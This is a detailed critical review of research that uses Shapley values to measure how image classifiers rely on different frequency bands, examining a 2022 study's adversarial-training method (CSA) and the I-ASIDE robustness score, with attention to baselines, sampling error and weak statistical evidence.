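The calculation is correct, but an error of 0.005 is large here. If the payoff is a probability, the 256 values of an image sum to less than 1, so they average below 0.004. Single values can be much larger in either direction because positive and negative values cancel in the sum. Chebyshev's inequality also overstates the likely error, and the usual standard error with 2,000 samples is about 0.001. That is precise enough for an average over many images, but less adequate for deciding whether a small value on one image is positive or negative, which the training method described below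 has to do.

Using the average variance over patches also weakens the guarantee, because the estimates vary more at low frequencies than at high ones, so low-frequency patches may need more samples. The 5% limit weakens it further because it applies to each patch separately, which would allow a dozen or so of the 256 patches on an image to be off by more than 0.005. Chen, Ren and Yan give no such calculation for ImageNet and attribute the lower number of samples to the amount of computation required.

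Estimating the Shapley values for a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) with 256 patches and 2,000 samples took about 152 seconds on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. This must be the time for a single image, since 2,000 orders of 256 patches require about half a million runs of the network. Making every coefficient its own player raised the time to about 631 seconds. At 152 seconds per image, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 88 days on the same card.

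Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* that computing Shapley values can take years for larger datasets. They consider Shapley values impractical to compute for Fourier components and propose a score that requires less computation. Their method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the image by gradient descent until the network's loss is low. It then measures how well each frequency of the adjusted image correlates with the original. The score does not satisfy the Shapley axioms, but it can be computed without evaluating coalitions of frequencies.

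### Is zero the natural baseline?

Chen, Ren and Yan argue that zero is the natural baseline for a convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and adds up the weighted pixels at each position. This is a linear operation, so its output for an image is the sum of its outputs for the separate waves:

$$f_{\text{conv}}(x)=\sum_{u,v}F(u,v)\,f_{\text{conv}}(w_{u,v})$$

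Here $w_{u,v}$ is the wave with frequency $(u,v)$ on its own. A wave with coefficient 0 adds nothing to the sum, so they conclude that 0 is the right value to represent an absent wave.

The equation also holds for pixels. An image is a sum of single bright pixels, each multiplied by its value, and a convolution of the image is the sum of the convolutions of those pixels. By the same reasoning, black would be the natural baseline for a pixel. Chen, Ren and Yan reject that conclusion, since they criticise pixel-based methods for choosing zero or the mean colour by intuition.

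The equation also covers only one convolution, whereas a network has nonlinear steps between its convolutions. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, where a low wave contributes $a=1$ and a high wave contributes $b=1$. The unit outputs 0 for each wave alone but 1 for both together, so its output for both is not the sum of its separate outputs. The softmax function at the end of the network is also nonlinear.

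Chen, Ren and Yan say that the network is approximately linear in the frequency components, but their sampling data are evidence against this. In a linear game, a player adds the same amount in every order, so its marginal contributions have zero variance. They measured a variance of 0.001814, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.043, roughly ten times the largest possible average of the 256 values. Sampling 2,000 orders would also be unnecessary if the network were linear, because removing each patch once from the full image would give its exact Shapley value.

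They also point out that Shapley values suit additive models best, which makes the question more pressing. For the product $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of zero, each variable gets a third of the result, whatever the variables' values. If a network combined frequencies this way, Shapley values would also give them equal credit, however different their strengths.

Liu and colleagues defend a zero baseline on other grounds. A photograph is a sum of waves, and setting the power of one wave to zero removes it without disturbing the rest, as an ordinary signal filter does. A blackened pixel, they argue, is still a pixel with a value. But blackening a pixel also removes one term from a sum and leaves the others alone, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Whether either removal is neutral depends on how the network reacts to what is left. The absence of fine waves in a region may itself be evidence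 of a clear sky, and therefore of an aeroplane. The machine-fault experiments showed that such an absence can matter a great deal. A zero baseline cannot detect this, because setting an already absent component to zero never changes the output.

Zero has one advantage as a baseline for waves. Software often shifts all pixel values by a constant before an image enters a network, which changes the colour that a zero pixel represents. The shift affects only $F(0,0)$, which Chen, Ren and Yan leave in place, so their baseline doesn't depend on how the brightness was encoded. Zero is therefore a sensible convention, though linearity doesn't make it the correct one.

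### Ordinary and attacked images

For the main comparison, Chen, Ren and Yan trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on adversarial examples. They attacked images with 20 steps of PGD within a bound of 8/255 and averaged the Shapley values of components with the same frequency.

In the standard network, low frequencies had clearly positive Shapley values on ordinary images, and high frequencies had values close to zero. On attacked images, the values of the high frequencies became strongly negative. In the adversarially trained network, low frequencies had positive values and high frequencies had values close to zero on both kinds of image. Chen, Ren and Yan infer that adversarial training removes the harm that high frequencies can do, but also loses the useful information in them.

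Wang and colleagues had concluded from occlusion that standard networks rely more on high frequencies for their predictions. The 2022 averages refine the hypothesis. A standard network gets most of its correct predictions from low frequencies, and high frequencies harm its predictions mainly when an attacker has altered them. On this account, high frequencies resemble the fine component in the earlier linear example, which had a large weight but lay close to its baseline. The experiments by de Mijolla and colleagues fit this account, although they used a different baseline. In one of their examples from Restricted ImageNet, sensitivity to higher frequencies led the non-robust network to mistake an attacked image of a primate for an insect.

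Part of the contrast on attacked images follows from arithmetic. The values always add up to the network's output for the correct class on the image minus its output for that class on the flat rectangle. After a successful attack on the standard network, the first term is close to 0, while the second should average about 0.1 over ten classes. The values must therefore sum to roughly −0.1, so if any frequencies keep positive values, others have to be negative. The adversarially trained network still classifies nearly half of the attacked images correctly, so its values have a clearly positive sum. The two networks' robust accuracies are therefore enough to predict that the standard network's values will be much lower overall. The experiment also shows that the loss falls mainly on the high frequencies, which the accuracies alone could not show.

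The pattern on CIFAR-100 was similar, but the standard network's values on attacked images were closer to zero. The same arithmetic may explain this difference. With 100 classes, the flat rectangle should score only about 0.01 on average, so the total has much less room to fall below zero. A VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network, behaved much like the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The paper contradicts itself about high frequencies on ordinary images. It first says that the standard network "barely exploits" them, since their average value is nearly zero, but one paragraph later it cites the same plot as evidence that they have a "remarkable positive impact". The second reading supports the conjecture that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on ordinary images because they ignore high frequencies. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with standard networks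 of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

Both statements might be true in a weaker form. High-frequency coefficients far outnumber low-frequency ones, so their total could match the low-frequency total even if their average value were much smaller. When Chen, Ren and Yan repeated the sampling five times, the high-frequency values were also somewhat larger in the standard network than in the adversarially trained one. But they don't report the high-frequency total, and without it the plot gives little support to the conjecture about accuracy.

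A later experiment that did not use Shapley values supports the finding about where in the frequency range the damage lies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all frequencies above a cutoff from attacked images, then raised the cutoff step by step. In standard convolutional networks, the low frequencies of attacked and ordinary images had almost the same effect. As higher frequencies returned, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to 0, while accuracy on ordinary images kept rising. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with four different attacks.

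Their results for other networks limit how far the 2022 findings extend. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, the attack already reduced accuracy at low and middle frequencies. Almost from the start, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones. In adversarially trained convolutional networks, the gap also opened at low and middle frequencies, and accuracy on attacked images levelled off without the sharp drop. This fits the near-zero high-frequency values that Chen, Ren and Yan found for such networks. It also suggests that adversarial training leaves a network vulnerable mostly through the frequencies it still uses. Chen, Ren and Yan studied only convolutional networks and name transformers as future work.

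### Differences between images and between classes

The averages hide large differences between images. Chen, Ren and Yan give values for two ImageNet photographs on a standard ResNet-50. For a goldfish, the components with positive values were mostly low frequencies, and a picture rebuilt from them showed the body of the fish. Those with negative values were mainly middle and high frequencies, and contained its outline and texture. For a shark the pattern was reversed, and the positive components contained the outline. So fine detail appears to help the network recognise some images and hinder it on others. Two photographs can't show how common each case is, but values also varied widely between CIFAR-10 images.

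These opposite effects cancel out when averaged, so a near-zero value for high frequencies doesn't show that the network ignores them. Removing high frequencies from a whole dataset and measuring the change in accuracy has the same weakness.

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on some CIFAR-10 classes than on others, although every class has the same number of images. They do well on cars, horses, ships and trucks, and badly on birds, cats, deer and dogs. Chen, Ren and Yan treat this difference as a question of fairness. For each class, they averaged the absolute Shapley values of the high-frequency components (those above 70% of the highest frequency) in the standard network, and compared this average with the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on the class. The correlation across the ten classes was −0.8765, so classes in which the standard network responds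 strongly to high frequencies tend to be less robust after adversarial training.

They attribute this to adversarial training discarding high-frequency information, which hurts the classes that depended on it most. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten data points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.55 if the classes are treated as independent observations. The classes aren't really independent, because most of the robust ones are vehicles and all four of the weak ones are animals. Cats and dogs look alike, so a small change can push a picture from one class into the other, and a standard network that has trouble telling them apart may react more strongly to every frequency component. Similarity between classes could therefore explain both of the correlated quantities, even if high frequencies played no role.

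Because the analysis averages absolute values, a high average means that high frequencies matter, whether they help the network or mislead it. It doesn't show that a class has more useful high-frequency information to lose. Repeating the analysis with low frequencies would help to separate the explanations. If the standard network's low-frequency values predicted the class differences equally well, the cause would probably be a general sensitivity. Chen, Ren and Yan report a similar negative relationship for VGG-16, but on the same ten classes, so the same difficulty applies.

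### Attacks restricted to some components

Chen, Ren and Yan also tested which parts of an adversarial perturbation make it effective. They computed a perturbation $\delta$ against the standard network, transformed it to the frequency domain, and kept only some of its coefficients. They then transformed these back and added the result to the image. They did this in four versions, keeping either the coefficients where the image had positive Shapley values, those where it had negative values, the low frequencies (below 40% of the maximum), or the high frequencies (above 60%).

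The full perturbation caused an error rate of nearly 100%. The part on positive components was almost as effective, while the part on negative components was much less effective. High frequencies were also more effective than low ones. The difference between positive and negative components makes sense, because an attacker can lower the correct class's score most by perturbing the components that support it. It also shows that the Shapley values of a clean image carry some information about where an attack on it will succeed.

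The comparison of high and low frequencies is harder to interpret because the masks don't hold the strength of the perturbation constant. If most of the original perturbation lies at high frequencies, keeping those frequencies keeps most of the attack. The high-frequency mask is also larger, covering about 440 of the 1,024 coefficients against about 260 for the low-frequency mask, if frequency is measured as distance from zero and the corner of the grid is the maximum. A fair test would rescale the high- and low-frequency parts of the perturbation to equal strength.

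The masks also separate the frequencies of an attack only after it has been computed. The attacker spread the changes over all frequencies and had no reason to make the low-frequency part work alone. An attacker limited to low frequencies would search for a perturbation within that limit, and it might be far more effective than the low-frequency part of an unrestricted attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a finer version of the same operation by swapping the frequencies of attacked and ordinary images above a moving cutoff. On a standard ResNet-18, accuracy fell gradually as they included more of the attacked image's higher frequencies. Their swap has the same limitation because it also starts from an unrestricted attack.

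Chen, Ren and Yan proposed an explanation for why attacks confined to low frequencies can succeed. For each frequency in ordinary CIFAR-10 images, they counted the components with significant positive or negative Shapley values in the standard network. Both kinds made up at least a tenth of the components at every frequency, and their shares were higher at low frequencies. An attacker restricted to low frequencies can therefore weaken components that support the correct class and strengthen components that oppose it. They concluded that a component's contribution doesn't necessarily depend on its frequency.

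The explanation is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. A component counted as significant if its absolute value exceeded 20% of the largest absolute value at the same frequency. Because this threshold is relative, many components would pass it even in a band where all the true values were zero and the estimates contained only sampling noise, and about half of them would be positive and half negative. The count can show that frequency doesn't determine the sign of a component's value, but not that components at every frequency matter equally, and the averages for the same network indicate that they don't.

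Liu and colleagues provide separate evidence that some components make the right answer less likely. When they deleted the Fourier components with the lowest scores under their own measure, the networks became more confident. In one case, removing the 15 highest-scoring components corrected a vision transformer's misclassification of an image. They also found that vision transformers could classify 80% of ImageNet samples correctly with only 4% of the components. If convolutional networks are similar, most of the components in a Shapley heatmap have little effect on their own, and the signs of their values may mean little.

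### Training with negative components

Chen, Ren and Yan based a training method, class-wise Shapley value-guided augmentation (CSA), on the negative components. They reasoned that a component with a negative value pushes the network towards a wrong class, so the network must have learned to associate that pattern with the wrong label. Training it more often on the pattern paired with the right label should correct this association and make the network harder to attack.

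The method starts with a network trained in the standard way. It computes the Shapley value of every frequency patch in the first 150 training images of each CIFAR-10 class (3% of the training set), or in 30 images per class for CIFAR-100 (6%). It then keeps only the patches with negative values in each image. In a horse image, these are the patterns that lowered the network's confidence in the "horse" class. Finally, the method groups the resulting images by class.

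Adversarial training then starts on a new network. Each time an image $x$ with label $y$ comes up, the method draws a picture $p$ of negative components from the collection for class $y$ and adds it to $x$ at reduced strength. It runs the usual attack on the mixture and trains the network to give the label $y$ anyway. Chen, Ren and Yan write the addition in terms of Fourier coefficients, but because the transform is linear, it amounts to laying one picture over another:

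$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{loss}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\alpha\,p+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The strength $\alpha$ grows steadily from 0 to 0.5 during training. The 8/255 bound applies only to the attack $\delta$, so the overlay can change pixels by much more than the attack can.

This reasoning has several weaknesses. A Shapley value measures a component's average effect across coalitions of components from the same image, and the same pattern may act differently when added to another image of a horse. Chen, Ren and Yan say that negative components look similar within a class, which makes this less of a worry. The values also come from a network under standard training, whereas the network that receives the overlays trains on attacked images and may make different mistakes. In their attack experiment,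 perturbations did the most damage on positive components, which does not seem to support training on negative ones.

Chen, Ren and Yan describe the extra computation as small. For CIFAR-10, processing 1,500 images at 152 seconds each takes about 63 hours on the graphics card they timed. However, they reused the overlays from ResNet-18 on two other architectures without computing new values.

### Results of the training method

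They tested CSA with ordinary PGD training and with TRADES, a kind of adversarial training that fits the network to unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes its prediction. Robust accuracy often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines (robust overfitting), so they report results for both the best and last checkpoints, which are saved states of the network. The table compares each baseline with the same training plus CSA. All figures are percentages, and the tests used a bound of 8/255.

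| Network, dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.83 → 81.57 | 46.52 → 47.17 | 44.06 → 46.56 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.23 → 80.84 | 47.94 → 48.94 | 47.74 → 49.16 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.55 → 56.31 | 21.66 → 23.02 | 20.10 → 21.64 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, TRADES | 53.09 → 54.88 | 22.76 → 23.61 | 22.76 → 23.73 |
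| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.90 → 85.48 | 47.86 → 49.61 | 45.69 → 48.75 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.13 → 84.41 | 50.21 → 51.40 | 46.65 → 48.65 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, PGD | 77.90 → 75.42 | 43.68 → 43.68 | 42.70 → 43.53 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.86 → 80.09 | 42.50 → 44.13 | 42.67 → 43.97 |

CSA raised robust accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons at the best checkpoint and in all eight at the last. The average gain was about 1.1 points at the best checkpoint and 1.7 at the last. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given how consistent the gains are. However, the tables don't include variation across repeated training runs, and a single gain of 0.65 points could easily be partly luck.

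With ResNet-18 and PGD training, CSA mainly limited the loss of robustness after the best checkpoint. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy against AutoAttack fell by 2.46 points for the baseline and 0.61 points with CSA. Stopping the baseline at its best checkpoint would have given 46.52%, almost the same as the 46.56% that CSA reached at the end. At the best checkpoint, CSA raised accuracy against AutoAttack by 0.65 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.26 points. The trade-off was worse for VGG-16 under PGD training, where CSA did not improve robustness at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, it improved robustness by 0.83 points but lowered ordinary accuracy from 80.06% to 75.40%. Under TRADES, CSA reduced ordinary accuracy little or not at all.

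These gains are small compared with the progress from other sources. Bunzel's survey uses results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks tested with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the survey, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, reached 75.28% accuracy under the same bound of 8/255 and 93.6% on ordinary images. The 98 robust networks averaged 53.44%, above the best result with CSA, 51.40%. The leaderboard includes much larger networks and some trained on additional data, so this comparison doesn't show whether CSA would help a stronger baseline. Chen, Ren and Yan didn't try it on one.

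The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a control for the Shapley values. CSA overlays a partial image of one horse on an image of another and trains the network to label the result "horse". Any such overlay makes the training images more varied, which often reduces overfitting, and CSA helped most with overfitting. To show that the signs of the Shapley values matter, one would replace the negative components with an equal number chosen at random from the same images, or with the positive ones. Chen, Ren and Yan report neither test. They varied only the number of overlays per class, and found that 30 helped and more helped further.

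Two of Chen, Ren and Yan's results are also consistent with random components working about as well. Overlays from a ResNet-18 helped a WideResNet-28-10 more than they helped another ResNet-18, at least under PGD training. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't depend on the architecture, but it could equally mean that the details of one network's Shapley values don't matter much. The method also worked even though the sampling error and the split pairs would give many small components the wrong sign.

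The 2022 study also compared CSA with masking high frequencies before training, which should make a network more robust if those frequencies make it vulnerable. The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. At the best checkpoint, masking lowered robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 47.94% to 45.47% and ordinary accuracy from 81.23% to 78.14%. At the last checkpoint, robust accuracy was 45.14% with masking, 47.74% for the baseline and 49.16% with CSA. High frequencies already have Shapley values near zero in an adversarially trained network, so masking them may prevent little further harm while still removing any useful detail the network had kept.

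## Scoring whole models by frequency band: I-ASIDE

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, introduce I-ASIDE (Image Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition Explanation), a method for describing a network's use of frequencies over a whole dataset. It divides the spectrum into eight bands, computes a Shapley value for each, and condenses the eight values into one score meant to measure the network's robustness. This takes about a tenth of the roughly half a million network runs that Chen, Ren and Yan needed to explain one image. Because I-ASIDE needs only a network's outputs, Luo et al. could apply it to 18 ImageNet classifiers with very different architectures.

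### The signal-to-noise argument

The method starts from a property of photographs. Let $\text{ESD}_r(x)$ be the energy of image $x$ at frequency $r$, meaning the average squared size of the Fourier coefficients at distance $r$ from zero. In photographs this energy falls steeply as the frequency rises. Many perturbations have no such slope, and white noise has the same energy at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio for a perturbation $\Delta x$,

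$$\text{SNR}(r)=\frac{\text{ESD}_r(x)}{\text{ESD}_r(\Delta x)}$$

therefore falls with frequency too. Luo and colleagues measured it for four corruptions (white noise, Poisson noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur) and four attacks, including PGD. They scaled each perturbation to 10% of the image's energy. The ratio fell in these tests, and at high frequencies the perturbations began to overwhelm the image. They therefore call low frequencies robust features and high frequencies non-robust features.

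Blur needs a different explanation from noise because its perturbation, the detail it removes, is proportional to the image. If blurring multiplies a wave by $g$, the ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy is $1/(1-g)^2$, regardless of the wave's original energy. This ratio falls as frequency rises only because blur removes a larger fraction of high-frequency waves.

A perturbation with 10% of an image's energy is also large. If the image's pixel values have a root mean square of half the full range, the perturbation changes a typical pixel by about 40 steps out of 255, while attacks are usually limited to 8. A perturbation a fifth as large would raise the ratio of image energy to perturbation energy 25 times at every frequency, and it would overwhelm fewer waves.

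To support the argument, Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three versions of STL-10, a set of small photographs, replacing any missing frequencies with those of other training images. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows accuracy under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

| Informative frequencies | Training images | Validation images | Validation images with noise |
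|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.05 | 96.10 | 92.60 |
| Below 0.3 of the maximum | 97.13 | 98.80 | 98.00 |
| Above 0.3 of the maximum | 96.18 | 56.70 | 26.70 |

Noise lowered the accuracy of the low-frequency network by 0.8 points and that of the high-frequency network by 30 points, as the argument predicts. But the low-frequency network was also the most accurate on clean validation images, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that low frequencies alone cannot give high accuracy. This network also did better on validation images than on its training images, which is odd, and the paper does not explain why.

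### Eight bands and 256 coalitions

The players are eight frequency bands, shaped as square rings around zero frequency. The two coefficients that make up a wave always fall in the same ring, so I-ASIDE, unlike the 2022 study, never splits them between players. It sets the coefficients in absent bands to zero. The lowest band contains the zero-frequency coefficient, so its value includes the effect of average brightness, which Chen, Ren and Yan had excluded. If the rings have equal width, the lowest band of a 224 by 224 pixel image holds 784 coefficients and the highest holds 11,760.

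Eight players form 256 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them. With 200 images, this takes 51,200 runs of the network. The only sampling error comes from the choice of images.

The payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Writing $x_S$ for an image that contains only the bands in $S$,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\log f_y(x_S)\bigr]-C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\log f_y(x_\varnothing)\bigr]$$

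By linearity, a band's Shapley value in this game equals the average of its Shapley values on the individual images. De Mijolla and colleagues computed the same kind of global value, but used probabilities instead of log-probabilities.

Luo and colleagues chose the logarithm because it connects the payoff to information theory. They prove the identity

$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+C+v(S)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,f)\bigr]$$

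The left side is the mutual information between the filtered images and their labels, which is how much seeing an image reduces uncertainty about its label. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image. The last term measures how far the network's probabilities $f$ are from the true probabilities $P$. The information about the labels in the filtered images therefore equals the information the network uses plus the information it fails to use.

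For example, with 1,000 equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label is $\ln 1000\approx6.91$. If the network's average log-probability for the correct label is −2, it uses 4.91 units of information. If its probabilities diverge from the true ones by 0.5 on average, the images contain 5.41 units of information about the label. The constants cancel when a band joins a coalition, so the band's Shapley value is the average increase in the information the network uses.

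This reading fails when a network is confidently wrong. An average log-probability of −9 would mean that the network uses −2.09 units of information, which is impossible. Confident errors are likely on filtered images because such images are unfamiliar to the network. The logarithm also gives these errors great weight. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the payoff drops by 0.59, but if it falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the payoff drops by 6.9, even though the network is wrong at both of these lower probabilities. In a later conference poster, *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan write a band's contribution as a change in the mutual information between the network's output and the label. Mutual information cannot be negative, so it can differ from the payoff in the paper.

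### From eight values to one score

To compare networks, Luo and colleagues subtract the smallest of the eight Shapley values from all of them and divide by the new total:

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{\phi_i-\min_j\phi_j}{\sum_k\bigl(\phi_k-\min_j\phi_j\bigr)}$$

They call the result the spectral importance distribution. It sums to 1, and the least important band always gets 0. The spectral robustness score then gives band $i$ the weight $\beta^i$, with $\beta=0.75$, so the weights fall from 1 for the lowest band to about 0.13 for the highest. It compares the weighted sum with the sum for a network that uses all $M$ bands equally:

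$$\text{score}=\frac{\Bigl|\sum_i\beta^i\,\bar\phi_i-\frac1M\sum_i\beta^i\Bigr|}{\sqrt{\sum_i\beta^{2i}}-\frac1M\sum_i\beta^i}$$

An even split scores zero because networks with random weights showed no preference for any band in the paper's tests. But the formula for $\bar\phi_i$ always gives one band 0, so no network can have a perfectly even distribution. If all eight values were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, and if they were nearly equal, it would magnify tiny differences.

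Subtracting the minimum also hides negative contributions, so the distribution cannot show whether the weakest band helped a little, did nothing or pushed the network towards wrong answers. In the 2022 study, negative values were the main effect of attacks on a standard network.

The absolute value causes a more serious problem because it makes the score count a preference for high frequencies as robustness. A four-band version of the score, with invented Shapley values listed from low to high frequency, shows both problems.

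| Network | Shapley values | Importance distribution | Weighted sum minus even split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | +0.160 | 0.213 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | −0.160 | 0.213 |
| C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | +0.110 | 0.147 |
| D | 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | +0.160 | 0.213 |

Network B relies mostly on high frequencies, yet it gets the same score as A, which has the reverse pattern, and a higher score than C, which relies more on low frequencies. The highest band makes network D's predictions worse, but D looks identical to A.

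The divisor is also wrong. It should be the largest possible difference, so that scores run from 0 to 1, but the derivation requires the importance both to be proportional to the weights and to lie entirely in a single band, which no distribution can satisfy. With eight bands, the highest possible score is about 0.52, for a network that uses only the lowest band. A network that used only the highest band would score 0.30. In the paper's tests of attacks and corruptions, the score axis runs from 0.26 to 0.36, so such a network would fall in the middle of the plots.

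The wrong divisor doesn't affect rankings, since it is the same for every network. The absolute value may not have affected the published rankings either, if all the trained networks favoured low frequencies. Removing the absolute value would have no drawback, and the score could then distinguish A from B.

### How well the score tracks robustness

Luo and colleagues compared the score with several measures of robustness and report that it correlates with all of them. They show scatter plots but give no correlation coefficients.

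For corruptions, Luo and colleagues use published errors on ImageNet-C, a copy of ImageNet with 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. The error is scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100. They plot AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. With five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The other tests use eight networks, for which the threshold is 0.71. They measure the mean prediction error, which is the average change in the probability of the correct class when someone perturbs the image:

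$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl|f_y(x)-f_y(x^*)\bigr|$$

The perturbations $x^*$ were white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, blur with kernels from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels, and two attacks with bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. The attacks were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones.

This measure favours unconfident networks. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 can lose at most 0.3, while one that starts at 0.9 can lose up to 0.9. The paper doesn't report robust accuracy, which doesn't have this weakness.

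The error sizes are puzzling. At a bound of 0.1, the error axes for both attacks run from about 0.00005 to 0.1. An undefended network normally loses most of its confidence under such an attack, so the errors should be well above 0.1. For white noise of the same average size, the axis starts at about 0.006. If the points reach the ends of the axes, at least one network changed about a hundred times less under attack than any network did under random noise. The axes for FGSM and PGD are also identical at each bound, although PGD usually does much more damage. The paper doesn't report the number of PGD steps or the scale of the pixel values, so the cause is unclear. Until someone repeats these tests, they are weak evidence about adversarial robustness.

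The choice of $\beta$ adds to the doubt. Luo and colleagues chose 0.75 because it "achieves the best correlation with model robustness", then showed that the resulting score tracks robustness. They don't mention setting any networks aside for testing. With five or eight points, tuning even one parameter can noticeably inflate a correlation. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because every $\beta$ between 0 and 1 gives more weight to lower bands, and the parameter sets only how steeply the weights fall. Choosing $\beta$ on half the networks and testing the score on the other half would check for this inflation.

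Accuracy may also explain part of the relationship. Newer networks such as EfficientNet make fewer errors on ordinary images than AlexNet, and therefore usually make fewer on corrupted ones too. The paper doesn't check whether the score predicts robustness better than ordinary accuracy does. It also doesn't compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which would test the high-frequency hypothesis most directly.

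### Transformers and model size

Luo and colleagues also used I-ASIDE to compare architectures. They mapped the importance distributions in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The three vision transformers, Swin-B, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, formed a cluster and had the highest scores. Luo and colleagues conclude that transformers use more robust features than convolutional networks.

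The map shows that the three networks use frequencies in similar ways, but not that they are robust, because this comparison's only measure of robustness is the I-ASIDE score itself. Of the three, only ViT-B/16 appears in the tests with attacks and corruptions. Luo and colleagues cite other studies that found transformers more robust, but the evidence is mixed. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim (2024) found transformers particularly vulnerable to changes in the phase of low frequencies, which I-ASIDE counts as robust features.

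EfficientNetV2-S came close to the transformers. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the automated search that produced its architecture, which looked for accuracy at different image resolutions. Shrinking an image removes its highest frequencies, so a network that has to work at several resolutions should depend more on low ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing networks from searches with and without varied resolutions.

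The paper gives conflicting answers on whether model size matters. The text states that parameter counts "do not correlate with model robustness", but the caption of the accompanying figure states that I-ASIDE suggests they do matter. The figure seems to list the 18 networks in order of score, from SqueezeNet at the bottom to MaxViT-T at the top. That order has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the networks' published parameter counts, so larger networks did tend to score higher. The main exceptions are VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have many parameters and low scores. Without them the correlation would be about 0.75. The text also makes a weaker claim that is consistent with this correlation, which is that parameter counts alone don't determine which features a network uses.

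### Networks trained on wrong labels

Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong training labels. They trained a GoogLeNet, a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2 for 120 epochs on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and on each of five noisy versions in which 20% to 100% of the images had random labels. The importance distributions became more even as the share of random labels rose. Luo and colleagues conclude that networks use more non-robust features when the labels are noisy.

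The importance distribution cannot support that conclusion by itself. A network trained on entirely random labels cannot learn which images belong to which class, so no band helps it predict the correct label on new images, and only noise is left to divide between the bands. An even distribution can therefore mean that a network relies on all bands equally or that no band helps it at all. The Shapley values before normalisation would distinguish the two cases, because their total would shrink towards zero if no band helped, but normalisation discards the total. Luo and colleagues also present the experiment as showing how label noise affects robustness, but they measured only the importance distributions of these networks and did not attack or corrupt their inputs.

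### Baselines, sample size and stated limits

Luo and colleagues compared three ways to fill absent bands: zeros, random complex numbers, and coefficients from another image. They computed distributions for a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNetV2-S using each method and judged the results "rather similar". De Mijolla and colleagues used the third method as their baseline, so this comparison helps indicate whether their results can be compared with those of the 2022 study. The similarity is encouraging for broad bands, but Luo and colleagues tested only two networks and reported the results as bar charts without numbers.

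The agreement between zeros and random numbers may mean little. The random coefficients have an average squared size of 1, whereas the paper defines Fourier coefficients as sums over all pixels. On a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, random coefficients of that size would produce noise of less than 1/255, so the two baselines would be practically the same.

Luo and colleagues justified using 200 images with a convergence test. They increased the number of images from 50 to 500 and recorded how much the distribution of a ResNet-18 changed from one estimate to the next. Small changes show that the estimate has settled, but they don't measure how far it is from the true value. On ImageNet, 200 images can represent at most 200 of the 1,000 classes.

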